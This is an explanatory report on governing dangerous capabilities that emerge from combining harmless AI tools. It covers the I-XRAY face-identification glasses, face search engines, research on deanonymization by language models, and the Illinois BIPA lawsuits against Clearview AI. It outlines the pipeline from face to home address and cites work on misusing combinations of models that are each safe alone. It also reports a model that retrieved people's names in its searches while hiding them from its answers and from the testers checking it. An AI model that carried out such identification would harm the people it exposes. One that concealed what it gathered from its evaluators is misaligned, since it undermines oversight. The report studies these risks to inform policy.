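# Governing dangerous capabilities that arise from combining harmless AI tools

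## How do harmless AI tools add up to a dangerous one?

In 2024, two Harvard undergraduates, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system for finding out who a stranger is by looking at them. The wearer of a pair of camera glasses looked at someone in public, and about a minute and a half later the wearer's phone could show that person's name, home address, phone number and relatives. The students invented none of the main parts. They combined consumer glasses with a face search engine (which uses a photo of a face to find other photos of the same person and links to where they appear), a ChatGPT-style language model and a people-search website, all open to the public. "All the tools were there," Nguyen told the New York Times. "We just had the idea to combine them together" (*Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard*, The Star, 2024).

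The project is a clear example of a wider problem in AI governance. Companies offered each part openly, for purposes most people would find ordinary, and the danger appeared only when someone connected them. A legislature that wants to prevent the result has to decide whether to regulate the firm that made the glasses, the firm that indexed the faces, the students, or whoever ends up wearing the device. The law has the most experience with this choice in face recognition, because people have sued the companies that sell it and cities have banned their police from using it.

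### The parts of I-XRAY

*I-XRAY*, the document Nguyen and Ardayfio posted alongside a demonstration video, lists five technologies, starting with the camera. The students used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which cost about $300 and have a camera, speakers, a microphone and the ability to stream video to Instagram or Facebook, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*. They streamed to Instagram, and a computer program watched the feed and took screenshots, as Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* describes. They picked this model because it is hard to tell from ordinary glasses, but wrote that any hidden camera, or a discreet phone picture, would have worked just as well.

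The screenshots went to PimEyes, a face search engine that charges about $30 a month for a basic plan and markets itself as a way for people to track their own pictures online. PimEyes returned the addresses of web pages. The students' software collected the text of those pages and gave it to a language model (ChatGPT, according to Context), which inferred a name and an occupation. The students thought this step made I-XRAY new. Without a language model, a person would have had to open the links and work out which name on the page belonged to the face.

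Once the program had a name, it could query FastPeopleSearch, a site that gathers addresses, phone numbers, ages and relatives from public records and social media profiles. The site is free, runs on advertising and requires no sign-in, according to Redact's *FastPeopleSearch*. (Redact sells a service that removes such listings, so it has some interest in making the site sound alarming, but the students describe it similarly.) Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *FAQ*, citing the Federal Trade Commission, explains that no US federal law stops a company from publishing this kind of information. The fifth technology was a lookup service that took a phone number and returned part of a Social Security number (the first and last digits, by the students' account).

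The students' code connected a face to an address, which none of these products did alone. The glasses supplied an unnamed face, PimEyes supplied web links, and FastPeopleSearch supplied an address without a face.

One of the people they tried it on was Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person working on issues affecting Muslims in India. Hoda had written about marginalized communities there in an earlier career as a journalist. He didn't notice the small white light that shows when the glasses are recording, and he learned a month later that he was in a viral video.

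The video makes the system look instant and infallible, which it was not. The students told the Times that it worked on about a third of the people they tested, and the captions in the video got Hoda's name wrong. These are the builders' own figures from trials around campus, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, the figures describe four days of coding. The students told Context that a company with control of the whole system, such as Meta, could cut the time to ten seconds. (Meta has since put face recognition code for its glasses, under the internal name NameTag, into an app on millions of phones, according to a WIRED analysis in the University of Georgia's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*.)

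### How a face search engine works

The face search engine is the only one of the five technologies that most people had never heard of, and the students' program needed it to get from a face to a name. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* divides face recognition into three operations: detecting that an image contains a face, extracting the face's features into a mathematical representation, and comparing that representation with others.

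The operator of a search engine carries out the first two operations in advance, on as many photos as it can collect. PimEyes uses a crawler, a program that gathers images from across the open web. A neural network then turns each face into a faceprint (also called a template or an embedding), a list of numbers that software uses to compare faces. Apple's Photos app, for example, computes 128 numbers per face, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, said his index held no more than about 2.1 billion faces in *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, a 2022 interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org.

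In the systems that *FoggySight* (2020) describes, engineers use labeled photos to train the network to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. Nobody chooses what each number measures, though journalists often describe the numbers as measurements such as the distance between the eyes. Pre-trained networks for this purpose are free to download, so a new entrant mainly has to supply the photos.

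A query goes through the same steps. The engine computes a faceprint from the uploaded photo, measures how close it lies to the stored ones, and returns the nearest. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two faceprints a and b, the software multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists taken as vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

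A value of 1 means that the two faceprints point in the same direction, and lower values mean they are less alike. A search always returns the nearest face, even if the right person is not in the index. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), an experiment on police lineups, deliberately relied on this. The researchers removed each suspect's own pictures from collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images, searched for the suspect anyway, and took the top result, which had to be somebody else. Many systems therefore show only candidates above a minimum score, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). That reduces false matches but doesn't eliminate them. When Michigan Public (2023) published a sample of PimEyes results, one of the faces belonged to a different person.

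Given a clear enough image, the best face recognition algorithms find the right entry in a government database of 12 million people in 99.9 percent of searches, in under a second, according to the National Academies. I-XRAY's success rate of one in three is probably due less to the matching itself than to blurry video frames, people with few photos on the open web, and pages that show a face but give no name. If so, the rate should improve as cameras and language models do, even without better face recognition.

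A face search engine can do all this without storing a single name, as PimEyes often stresses. "Our results are links to already public webpages, not identities," Gobronidze said in Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing*, which covers a late 2025 dispute over whether activists were using the site to identify immigration officers. He also denies that PimEyes performs biometric recognition, and calls it a search for similar images. His account is mostly fair as a description of one component, though Marsha Blackburn, the senator in that dispute, called the distinction semantic. In I-XRAY, the links were enough to identify people because a language model then read them.

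### What the students released and how PimEyes responded

According to *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), the coding took four days and the decision to publish took a month. Nguyen and Ardayfio released the video, the document listing the components, and a guide to removing oneself from face search engines and people-search sites. They did not release the code, as Nguyen said in the first news report, 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. When investors offered money to develop the glasses further, Ardayfio said they had no wish to commercialize them.

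Ardayfio defended publishing by telling Henkel and Kremer that the people who might misuse such a system are several orders of magnitude fewer than the tens of millions who now know that these tools exist. But the two numbers can't be compared directly. A stalker who copies the idea can do serious harm to one person, while a viewer who learns about PimEyes gains something only by acting on it, and nobody knows how many did. Gobronidze said in Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* that the students had provided "a blueprint for malicious individuals." Reason's columnist replied that malicious individuals would have worked it out anyway, which seems right given how little there was to work out. In a later version of the document, Nguyen and Ardayfio took out the list of components "for reasons of public security and privacy," although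 the removal guide below it still named PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch.

The removal guide had at least one success. I-XRAY failed on Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*. For Cox, PimEyes was a chokepoint, meaning a component or service that a combination needs and cannot easily replace. It is less clear whether PimEyes is a chokepoint in general. The students' document mentions a second face search engine, though they found PimEyes the most accurate. Indicator, an online publication, reviewed a group of such services and got answers from only four. The students conceded that engines with no opt-out could appear. Some people also reported that they could not get FastPeopleSearch to delete their entries.

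PimEyes banned two accounts that belonged to the students, saying they had uploaded photos of people without consent. It also said it was investigating six more accounts and promised further safeguards. PimEyes' terms allow searches for personal use only, but Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, notes that nothing stops a user from uploading a photo of someone else. When Gobronidze was asked in the 2022 interview how PimEyes would know whether a user had a friend's permission, he answered, "We don't know this and we don't check it." He said checking would require users to hand over far more personal data than a photograph, which is a real drawback. The company looks for suspicious patterns instead, such as 1,200 searches in a day or a user who uploads pictures of ten different women.

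Gobronidze also said that a developer would need an application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests directly to another, to run something like I-XRAY at scale, and that PimEyes does not provide one. But the students' program uploaded its screenshots to the ordinary website, which is enough for a system with one or two wearers, and a stalker needs no more than that.

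PimEyes later told Blackburn that it blocked 6,998 accounts for violating its terms between January 1 and November 1, 2025, and that it detected nearly all of the violations itself. That is weak evidence that it catches most abuse, because people usually never find out that a stranger has searched for their face, so outside reports would be rare however much abuse there was. The number of blocked accounts also doesn't show how many searches for strangers went through.

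### Whom a law could address

After the video spread, Meta's spokesman pointed out that the students' method would work with any camera, phone or recording device. Gobronidze told Context that responsibility lay with the publishers of the content, not the search engines that index it. Two years earlier, he had said it lay with the user. Blackburn accused PimEyes of playing down its role in "a chain of potential harms." Fixed names for the links in the chain make such claims easier to sort out.

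A component is a tool, model, dataset or device that someone sells or publishes for ordinary purposes. A combination is several components connected so that the output of one feeds the next and together they do something that none does alone. The integrator is the person or company that connects them, for sale or for private use. A law could also address several parties besides the integrator.

| Party | Role | In I-XRAY |
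| --- | --- | --- |
| Component maker | Makes or runs a tool that others can build on | Meta, PimEyes, the developer of the language model |
| Data supplier | Collects or publishes the information that the tools search | FastPeopleSearch, the Social Security lookup service, PimEyes, the websites that carried the photos |
| Integrator | Connects the components | Nguyen and Ardayfio |
| Customer | Buys or adopts the finished combination | Nobody |
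| End user | Points it at a particular person | Nguyen and Ardayfio |

PimEyes appears twice because it runs a search tool and also owns the index of faces that makes the tool useful. The students appear twice because they both built the device and wore it. In commercial cases, different parties usually hold these roles. With Clearview AI, a face search company that sells to police, the customer is a police department and the end user is an officer. The table leaves out the person whose face is searched because a law would protect that person, not regulate them. In practice, opt-outs and removal guides leave that person to do the work of protecting themselves.

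Lawmakers can choose among three kinds of rule. A capability rule forbids or restricts making, selling or having a tool because of what it can do. An example is a ban on selling face search to the public. A use rule forbids or restricts an act, such as identifying a stranger without consent, whatever tool performs it. An integrator rule places duties on whoever connects components into a working system. In this case, it would have applied to two students whose code took four days to write.

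### The Illinois statute

When Nguyen and Ardayfio presented I-XRAY to a Harvard class on privacy, a student asked whether it was legal. Nguyen said they had broken some companies' terms of service but not the law. He may well have been right in Massachusetts, though perhaps not in Illinois. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told the Times that Massachusetts does not prohibit identifying people with face recognition, although it does forbid recording conversations without consent.

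The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs themselves. It binds any "private entity," including individuals, companies and associations. It does not apply to state and local government agencies, contractors while they are working for those agencies, or financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules.

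A private entity's central duty is to notify a person in writing and receive a written release before it obtains their biometric identifier by any means, including purchase. The notice must include the purpose and duration. An entity that already holds such data must keep it secure and publish a schedule for destroying it no later than three years after the entity's last contact with the person. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and it may disclose the data only with consent or under a few listed exceptions, such as a warrant.

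If the students had walked around Chicago instead of Cambridge, BIPA could in principle have applied to them as individuals. A court would first have had to decide whether they had obtained anyone's faceprint or had only sent PimEyes a photo. In the terms set out above, BIPA is closest to a use rule, because it forbids taking a faceprint without permission but does not restrict the software itself. That distinction may matter little to a company with two billion faces in its index, since it has no practical way to ask all those people for permission.

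BIPA stands out because anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher, plus attorneys' fees. The court can also order the defendant to stop.

For a time these sums could multiply, because the Illinois Supreme Court had held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation. In another case, Reginald Clay alleged that the Union Pacific railroad had required about 1,500 fingerprint scans from him for access to its facilities, which comes to $7.5 million for one plaintiff by the calculation in Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. In August 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method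 counts as one violation with at most one recovery, as does repeated disclosure to the same recipient. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that the amendment also governs cases that were pending when it passed, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The law firm Thompson Coburn cautioned after the decision that Illinois' appellate courts had not yet ruled on the point and could disagree.

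The amendment matters most to employers who scan the same workers every day. It helps a face search company much less, because the company's potential liability grows with the number of people in its index, not the number of times it scans each person. At $1,000 per person, an index of a million Illinois residents would still create $1 billion in potential liability.

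## Can safety be judged one tool at a time?

A firm that reviews a product before release usually asks what that product can do. A reviewer who tested the parts of I-XRAY one at a time would have correctly concluded that none of them can find an unnamed person's address from a photo of their face. That conclusion stays true after someone connects the parts, but it doesn't protect the person in the photo, because the combined system can find their address.

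### Why a check on each part can fail

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduced the problem to three capabilities. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are harmless, that f is a forbidden result, and that a system reaches f only if it has both u₁ and u₂. Write cl(A) for everything a system can reach when it starts with the capabilities in A. Then:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},  cl({u₂}) = {u₂},  cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

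Someone who tests u₁ alone finds no route to f, and the same goes for u₂. Separate tests don't reveal the route only because f requires both ingredients. If one ingredient were enough, whichever component had it would fail its own test, and checking components one at a time would work.

Spera concedes that the idea is old. Security researchers have long studied how an intruder can combine minor permissions into a major one, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an earlier proof by McCullough that two secure systems can form an insecure one. Spera also works for a software vendor and has a provisional patent on a method for checking combinations. These interests hardly matter for a proof short enough to check, but they matter a little more for the paper's estimate that 42.6 percent of recorded tasks involving several tools contain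 a step that needs two or more things at once. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that such steps are dangerous.

There are too many combinations of tools to test them all. A thousand products form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can tell in every case whether an AI agent that can write and run any program will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are bounded, an algorithm can answer the question, but nobody knows a fast general method. These are worst-case results, though. A reviewer who already suspects a particular combination can build and test it, as researchers have done with combinations involving face recognition since at least 2011.

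### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

That summer, three Carnegie Mellon University researchers presented experiments that combined PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program, with public Facebook photos, as Acquisti later told the US Senate. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), by Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, describes the experiments in full.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to identify members of a dating site who used pseudonyms. They collected 277,978 Facebook profiles of people who probably lived in one North American city and 5,818 dating profiles from the same place. PittPatt compared more than 500 million pairs of faces. At least five people then graded the best match for each dating profile. At least two thirds of the graders called the pair a definite or likely match for 369 profiles (6.3 percent), and a majority did so for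 610 (10.5 percent).

The dating-site members were anonymous, so nobody knew which matches were correct, and the graders agreed with one another only moderately. Some of the matches are probably lookalikes. But a more determined search would have found more people, because the researchers used only one Facebook photo per person, considered only the top candidate, and could not match members who weren't in their Facebook collection.

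In the second experiment, 93 people passing through a campus building sat for three webcam pictures and then filled in a survey while software compared their faces with 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network. For 31 percent of the participants, all three graders agreed that the ten best candidates included the right person. When participants themselves looked through candidates drawn from a smaller collection, 33 percent found their own picture. The search took about three seconds. One man had told the researchers that his privacy settings would keep him hidden, but they found him through a friend's photo. Conditions were favorable because nearly all the participants were students at that college, and they sat still in front of a camera.

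In the third experiment, the researchers used the Facebook profiles of the 29 people they had identified by face to infer their interests and predict the first five digits of their Social Security numbers. Eighteen of the 29 answered a follow-up survey. About 75 percent of the inferred interests were right. The predicted digits were right for 3 of the 18 within two attempts and for 5 within four, while two random guesses would succeed 0.0028 percent of the time. The sample was tiny and included only people whose faces had already been matched. Among everyone who sat for the webcam, two attempts would work for roughly one person in twenty.

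The team then connected these steps in a phone app. It photographed a face, matched it to a Facebook profile, sent the name to people-search sites, and displayed the name and a predicted Social Security number. I-XRAY did much the same thing more than a decade later, but Acquisti and colleagues had to download and index the photos themselves. They predicted that search engines would eventually index faces the way they index text, a service PimEyes now sells.

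### Identification from text and ordinary photos

The Carnegie Mellon team needed pictures with names attached, but language models can also identify people from their writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and handles, then gave a description of each user to a model that could search the web. The model identified 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

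Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. When they tuned it so that nine in ten of its answers were right, it found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. An older statistical technique found 0.1 percent. They acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their résumé make little effort to stay anonymous, so the rates for careful users are probably lower.

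In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited a famous privacy failure in which researchers matched Netflix's anonymized film ratings to real people. They gave a model two of a person's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that person's record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time, better than the 56 to 60 percent achieved by the original hand-built method, but Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than that method, at 53 percent.

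In a larger test, Wen and Li (2026, *AgentDoxx*) generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person, and removed the names. The five best model configurations each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. All 822 had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and Wen and Li warn against treating the figure as the risk to the general population.

Photos without a recognizable face or landmark can reveal where someone was. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world and discarded any with famous landmarks or other direct signs of the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of the photos within one kilometer of where they were taken and 58.5 percent within 25 kilometers. When the researchers altered a few small telltale details in each photo, the one-kilometer rate fell to 3.8 percent.

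*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 13 models and 268 people with little experience of the task could work out where photos were taken. The researchers used 500 photos they had taken in California, many of them staged selfies and pictures of homes. With one guess, the reasoning models came within 1,850 feet of the right spot in 11.6 percent of cases on average. That rate is low, but without the Claude models, which often gave no address, it was about twice the human rate.

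### What a test of one model misses

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. A company that screens requests to its model has a similar difficulty detecting attempts to identify people. The system Lermen and colleagues built summarizes, searches and ranks, all of which look like ordinary use, and they doubt that providers could reliably block it.

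Models sometimes identify a person when the user hasn't asked for a name. Ko and colleagues made pairs of small tables with exactly one person in common and asked models innocent questions about them, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 percent. A filter that looked for requests to identify someone would not have blocked any of this. An instruction to protect privacy cut the linking to 7 percent or less on these questions. The tables had only ten rows each, so the exact rates mean little outside the experiment.

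Wen and Li found that a model can collect information it does not report. When told not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names in 143 interviews, so a tester who read only its answers would have given it a perfect score. But its searches had retrieved the person's name in 62 percent of the interviews. If an integrator's program can read those search results, leaving the names out of the answers does not protect those people.

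### When a component is a chokepoint

A combination needs every one of its steps to work, and this gives a regulator some hope of stopping it at a single point. Take an invented example. A face search finds a useful page for 70 percent of strangers, a language model extracts the right name from 90 percent of those pages, and an address lookup works for 60 percent of those names. The whole chain succeeds with probability

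0.70 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.378

or for about 76 people in 200. The table shows what happens to this chain when the face search changes.

| Face search available (invented figures) | Chain succeeds | People identified out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 70 percent engine | 37.8% | about 76 |
| Only a weaker, 50 percent engine | 27% | 54 |
| Both engines, if their failures are unrelated | 45.9% | about 92 |
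| None, and no substitute | 0% | 0 |

Without the better engine, the integrator identifies 22 fewer people out of 76. That is a nuisance, but a stalker looking for one particular person might not notice the difference. Without any face search, the project cannot continue. Whether the better engine is a chokepoint therefore depends much less on its own quality than on the quality of the next best engine. An order that closes one company may accomplish little if a mediocre rival stays open.

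The rates can be multiplied only because each is a share of the people for whom the previous step succeeded. Suppose instead that three companies had each tested their own product on the same 200 people, with perfect input every time, and had reported success rates of 70, 90 and 60 percent. The chain could then succeed for anywhere between 20 percent of people, if every failure fell on someone different, and 60 percent, if the failures fell on the same people. The true figure is probably closer to 60 percent, since someone with many photos online tends to have left a name and an address there too. So even accurate tests of every component would leave the danger of the combination uncertain by a factor of three.

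Wen and Li tested the effect of removing a component by running four models with and without web search. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 42 percent to 11 percent without search. For that model, search is close to a chokepoint. Three newer models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified 15 to 28 percent of all 822 people without search, using only what they had learned in training. A chokepoint can therefore weaken even if the component stays the same, because another part of the chain has gained the ability it provided.

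### Could a patient searcher do the same?

A skeptic could still say that the combination adds little, because the photos, posts and addresses were already public and a patient person with a search engine could have connected them. Lermen and colleagues partly agree. They write that their models rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the difference is the cost.

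The drop in cost is large, however. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 a profile for work that they say could take an investigator hours. If each profile took three hours, which is a plausible assumption, a thousand would occupy one person full time for a year and a half, while the model would cost at most $4,000. Shi and colleagues spent about 17 cents per photo.

The most striking Carnegie Mellon figures are those for speed. The computers compared the 500 million pairs of faces in about 15 hours. The human graders took 14 seconds per pair, so one person would have needed almost 2 million hours to compare them all. This comparison is somewhat unfair because a person could dismiss most pairs at a glance when the age or sex is wrong. But even if 99.9 percent of the pairs took no time, the rest would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

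Patience also doesn't make people good at recognizing strangers. In tests that *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reviews, untrained people were right about 90 percent of the time when judging whether two clear, front-facing photos showed the same person. With realistic changes in pose, lighting and expression, they were right 66 percent of the time. Someone with that error rate who checked thousands of faces would end up with many false matches.

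The evidence that models are better than people at finding places is weaker. Luo and colleagues compared them with novices recruited online, and an experienced investigator might well have done better than both.

The skeptic's argument is strongest for a stalker who has one victim and plenty of time. A former partner who already knows the victim's name needs only the people-search site and gains nothing from face recognition. The argument is much weaker when the target is a stranger on a train, because a name that takes three weeks to find comes too late for the stalker to follow them home. It fails almost completely for someone who wants to name everyone in a photograph of a protest. Few people would have had the patience to do that by hand, and the protesters could reasonably count on that to keep them anonymous.

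## What did suing Clearview AI in the United States achieve?

Police can use Clearview AI's face search engine to identify people in a photograph of a protest. In 2021 EFF, a digital rights group that has filed briefs against the company, reported that Miami police had worked with Clearview to identify people at a recent protest.

Clearview is an integrator. Its software scraped (copied) photos from public websites, computed a faceprint for each face, and provided a page for searching them. People had posted the photos for ordinary reasons, and face recognition was an established technique. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the company in 2017. Its database held three billion images by early 2020 and about ten billion by October 2021, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a 2025 opinion by Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for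 the Northern District of Illinois.

Unlike the Harvard students, Clearview sold its combination of tools. Its early customers included police departments and retailers, and plaintiffs allege that it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. Few people had heard of the company until the New York Times described it on January 18, 2020. Lawyers filed the first federal class action four days later.

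### The ACLU's case

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Its co-plaintiffs included groups that work with survivors of sexual violence, sex workers and Latina women. They alleged that Clearview had taken Illinois residents' faceprints without the notice and written consent that BIPA requires. According to the ACLU, they sought no damages, only an order requiring Clearview to delete those faceprints and stop collecting new ones without consent.

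In *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, Clearview AI replied that there was nothing left to stop. It said it had cancelled all its contracts with private customers worldwide and with Illinois police, and had stopped computing faceprints from photos that it could tell came from Illinois. BIPA exempts contractors while they work for state and local agencies, so Clearview argued that the statute did not cover a company with only government customers.

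The ACLU's suit can't have caused the cancellations, because Clearview's general counsel described them in a declaration of May 6, 2020, three weeks before the ACLU sued. The newspaper story and the earlier suits probably did, as the first class action came more than three months before the declaration. But nothing obliged Clearview to keep its private customers out, so it could have taken them back once the attention passed.

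### Is making a faceprint a form of speech?

Clearview's most ambitious defense was the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court has held that creating and sharing information counts as speech. Clearview argued that it did this when it gathered public photos, analyzed them and returned search results. It also argued that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a photo on a public website. It asked for strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive.

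Clearview's argument matters beyond this case because most of the combinations described so far consist of collecting and analyzing public information. If that were fully protected speech, a legislature could do little about any of them. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer filed a brief supporting Clearview, which the ACLU answered in *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

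The ACLU argued that taking a faceprint is conduct. It compared the act to extracting someone's DNA profile from traces left on a water bottle, which is different from publishing a photo of them.

Judge Pamela Meyerson took a middle position when she refused to dismiss the case in August 2021. She held that making faceprints involves some expression and deserves some protection, but that laws restricting it need only pass a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. A law passes if the government has the power to enact it, it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it burdens speech no more than necessary.

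Meyerson found that BIPA passed First Amendment scrutiny because it restricts faceprints "not for what it expresses, but for the risks it poses," as JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021) quotes her. Clearview could still collect photos, republish them and give an opinion about who was in them, and needed permission only to create faceprints. When Clearview objected that this would damage its business, she answered that it had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal in every state.

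Six months later, Coleman reached the same result in the federal litigation, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). She reasoned that although the photos were public, the faceprints were not, because nobody had published those measurements until Clearview extracted them. She also rejected the argument that BIPA's exception for photographs covers anything computed from a photograph. Illinois courts had uniformly held that the identifier is the set of measurements, whatever medium they came from.

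These rulings mean that a company can't defend a product merely by showing that it was built entirely from public material. But the courts could rule this way because the Illinois legislature had already required consent for faceprints. I-XRAY then used a language model to infer a name from public web pages, a step that BIPA doesn't mention. A law against that step would probably face a harder constitutional challenge, since reporters and historians also work out who people are from published text.

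The rulings also do not fully settle the law. Both came from trial judges who had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, and no appeals court has ruled on Clearview's free-speech defense. Coleman also left open whether BIPA covers Clearview's conduct, since the law applies only to violations that happen mainly in Illinois and Clearview says it did its scraping and built its database in New York. She thought the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to Illinois to continue, but wanted evidence before deciding.

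### What Clearview agreed to in 2022

The ACLU and Clearview settled in May 2022 without any admission of wrongdoing. Judge Meyerson of the Circuit Court of Cook County made the main restrictions binding on May 11 in the *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022). The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains the remaining terms.

| What Clearview must do | For how long |
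| --- | --- |
| Keep private companies and individuals across the US out of its database, unless BIPA permits access | Permanently, unless the law changes to allow it |
| Keep out Illinois state and local agencies, including police, and all private entities in Illinois | Until May 11, 2027 |
| Filter photos with Illinois location data out of search results | Until May 11, 2027 |
| Let Illinois residents opt out of search results and future collection | No fixed end |
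| Delete the faceprints it made before it ended private access | Once it no longer has to preserve them as evidence, but it may make them again |

The ACLU called the result a big win, and the first item mostly justifies that. It turned a promise that Clearview could have dropped at any time into a nationwide court order, although the plaintiffs had sued under one state's law. But Clearview could still offer the database to banks, which BIPA exempts, and sell companies its matching algorithm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Ton-That said at the time that the company had no plans to provide the database to anyone but government agencies.

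The deletion term achieved much less. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" the faceprints while working only for governments, and that this would not be a breach. Clearview could delete the old faceprints and compute new ones from the same photos.

The protections for Illinois residents are also incomplete. To opt out, a resident has to send Clearview a photo, which the company uses to recognize and block other photos of that person "to the best of Clearview's ability." The location filter relies on location data attached to a photo, so it misses a Chicagoan's picture if the file lacks that data or the picture was taken in Florida. Clearview agreed to spend $50,000 advertising the opt-out in Illinois, which has more than 12 million residents.

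Clearview agreed to stop selling to Illinois police for five years, a concession the ACLU might not have won at trial because BIPA exempts contractors working for state and local agencies. From May 11, 2027, Clearview may sell to Illinois police again unless the legislature acts. The ACLU also promised not to sue again over the same practices. It may ask the court to modify that promise only after the ban expires, and only if a new law restricts Clearview's sales to Illinois agencies.

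### A defendant that could not pay

The class actions sought money as well as an order. Eleven of them ended up before Coleman, covering practically everyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. (Another BIPA suit went back to state court in 2020. Coleman ruled that plaintiffs who asked only for the statute's fixed damages had not claimed the concrete harm that federal courts require, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suit against Clearview AI remanded to state court*.)

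Most of the people covered had weak claims. Illinois residents could rely on BIPA. Residents of California, New York and Virginia could rely on older laws, mostly about the unauthorized use of a person's name or picture. Everyone else had only a general claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself at their expense. Coleman described the claims outside BIPA as "more square-peg-round-hole in nature."

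The problem with the strong claims was that they were worth more than the company. An estimate from January 2024 valued all of Clearview at about $225 million. If its database held a million Illinois residents, damages at BIPA's $1,000 rate would have been $1 billion, more than four times the company's value, and at the rate for reckless violations they would have been 22 times. The whole company was worth enough to pay $1,000 each to only 225,000 people, fewer than one in fifty Illinois residents. A court might have awarded less, because the Illinois Supreme Court had not settled whether judges must grant the full sum. But Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, said that Clearview could not afford even a judgment of tens of millions. He doubted that it had enough money to reach the end of a trial.

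Bankruptcy would not necessarily have ended the business either. Some of Clearview's lenders held a security interest in its technology, so they would have been paid before the people in the database. The lenders could presumably have sold the technology to someone else.

Coleman had ruled in 2022 that Ton-That and Schwartz could be personally liable, because the plaintiffs alleged that the two founders had directed the collection themselves. This ruling is a useful precedent against integrators who work through a small company. But it doesn't solve the problem of a billion-dollar bill, and the proposed settlement would have released both founders.

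### The settlement for 23 percent of the company

The first round of talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would instead receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, estimated at $51.75 million.

Clearview would pay the class this money if it later sold shares to the public, merged or sold itself. Otherwise, a retired judge acting for the class could sell the right to the stake, or could demand, by September 30, 2027, 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

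The lawyers would take 39.1 percent of the money, leaving about $31.5 million for people who filed claims. Each Illinois resident who filed would get ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the average payment would have been between about $250 and $485.

An invented example shows how much the ratio matters. If 40,000 claimants came from Illinois, 20,000 from the other three named states, and 40,000 from the rest of the country, they would hold 540,000 shares between them, each worth about $58.

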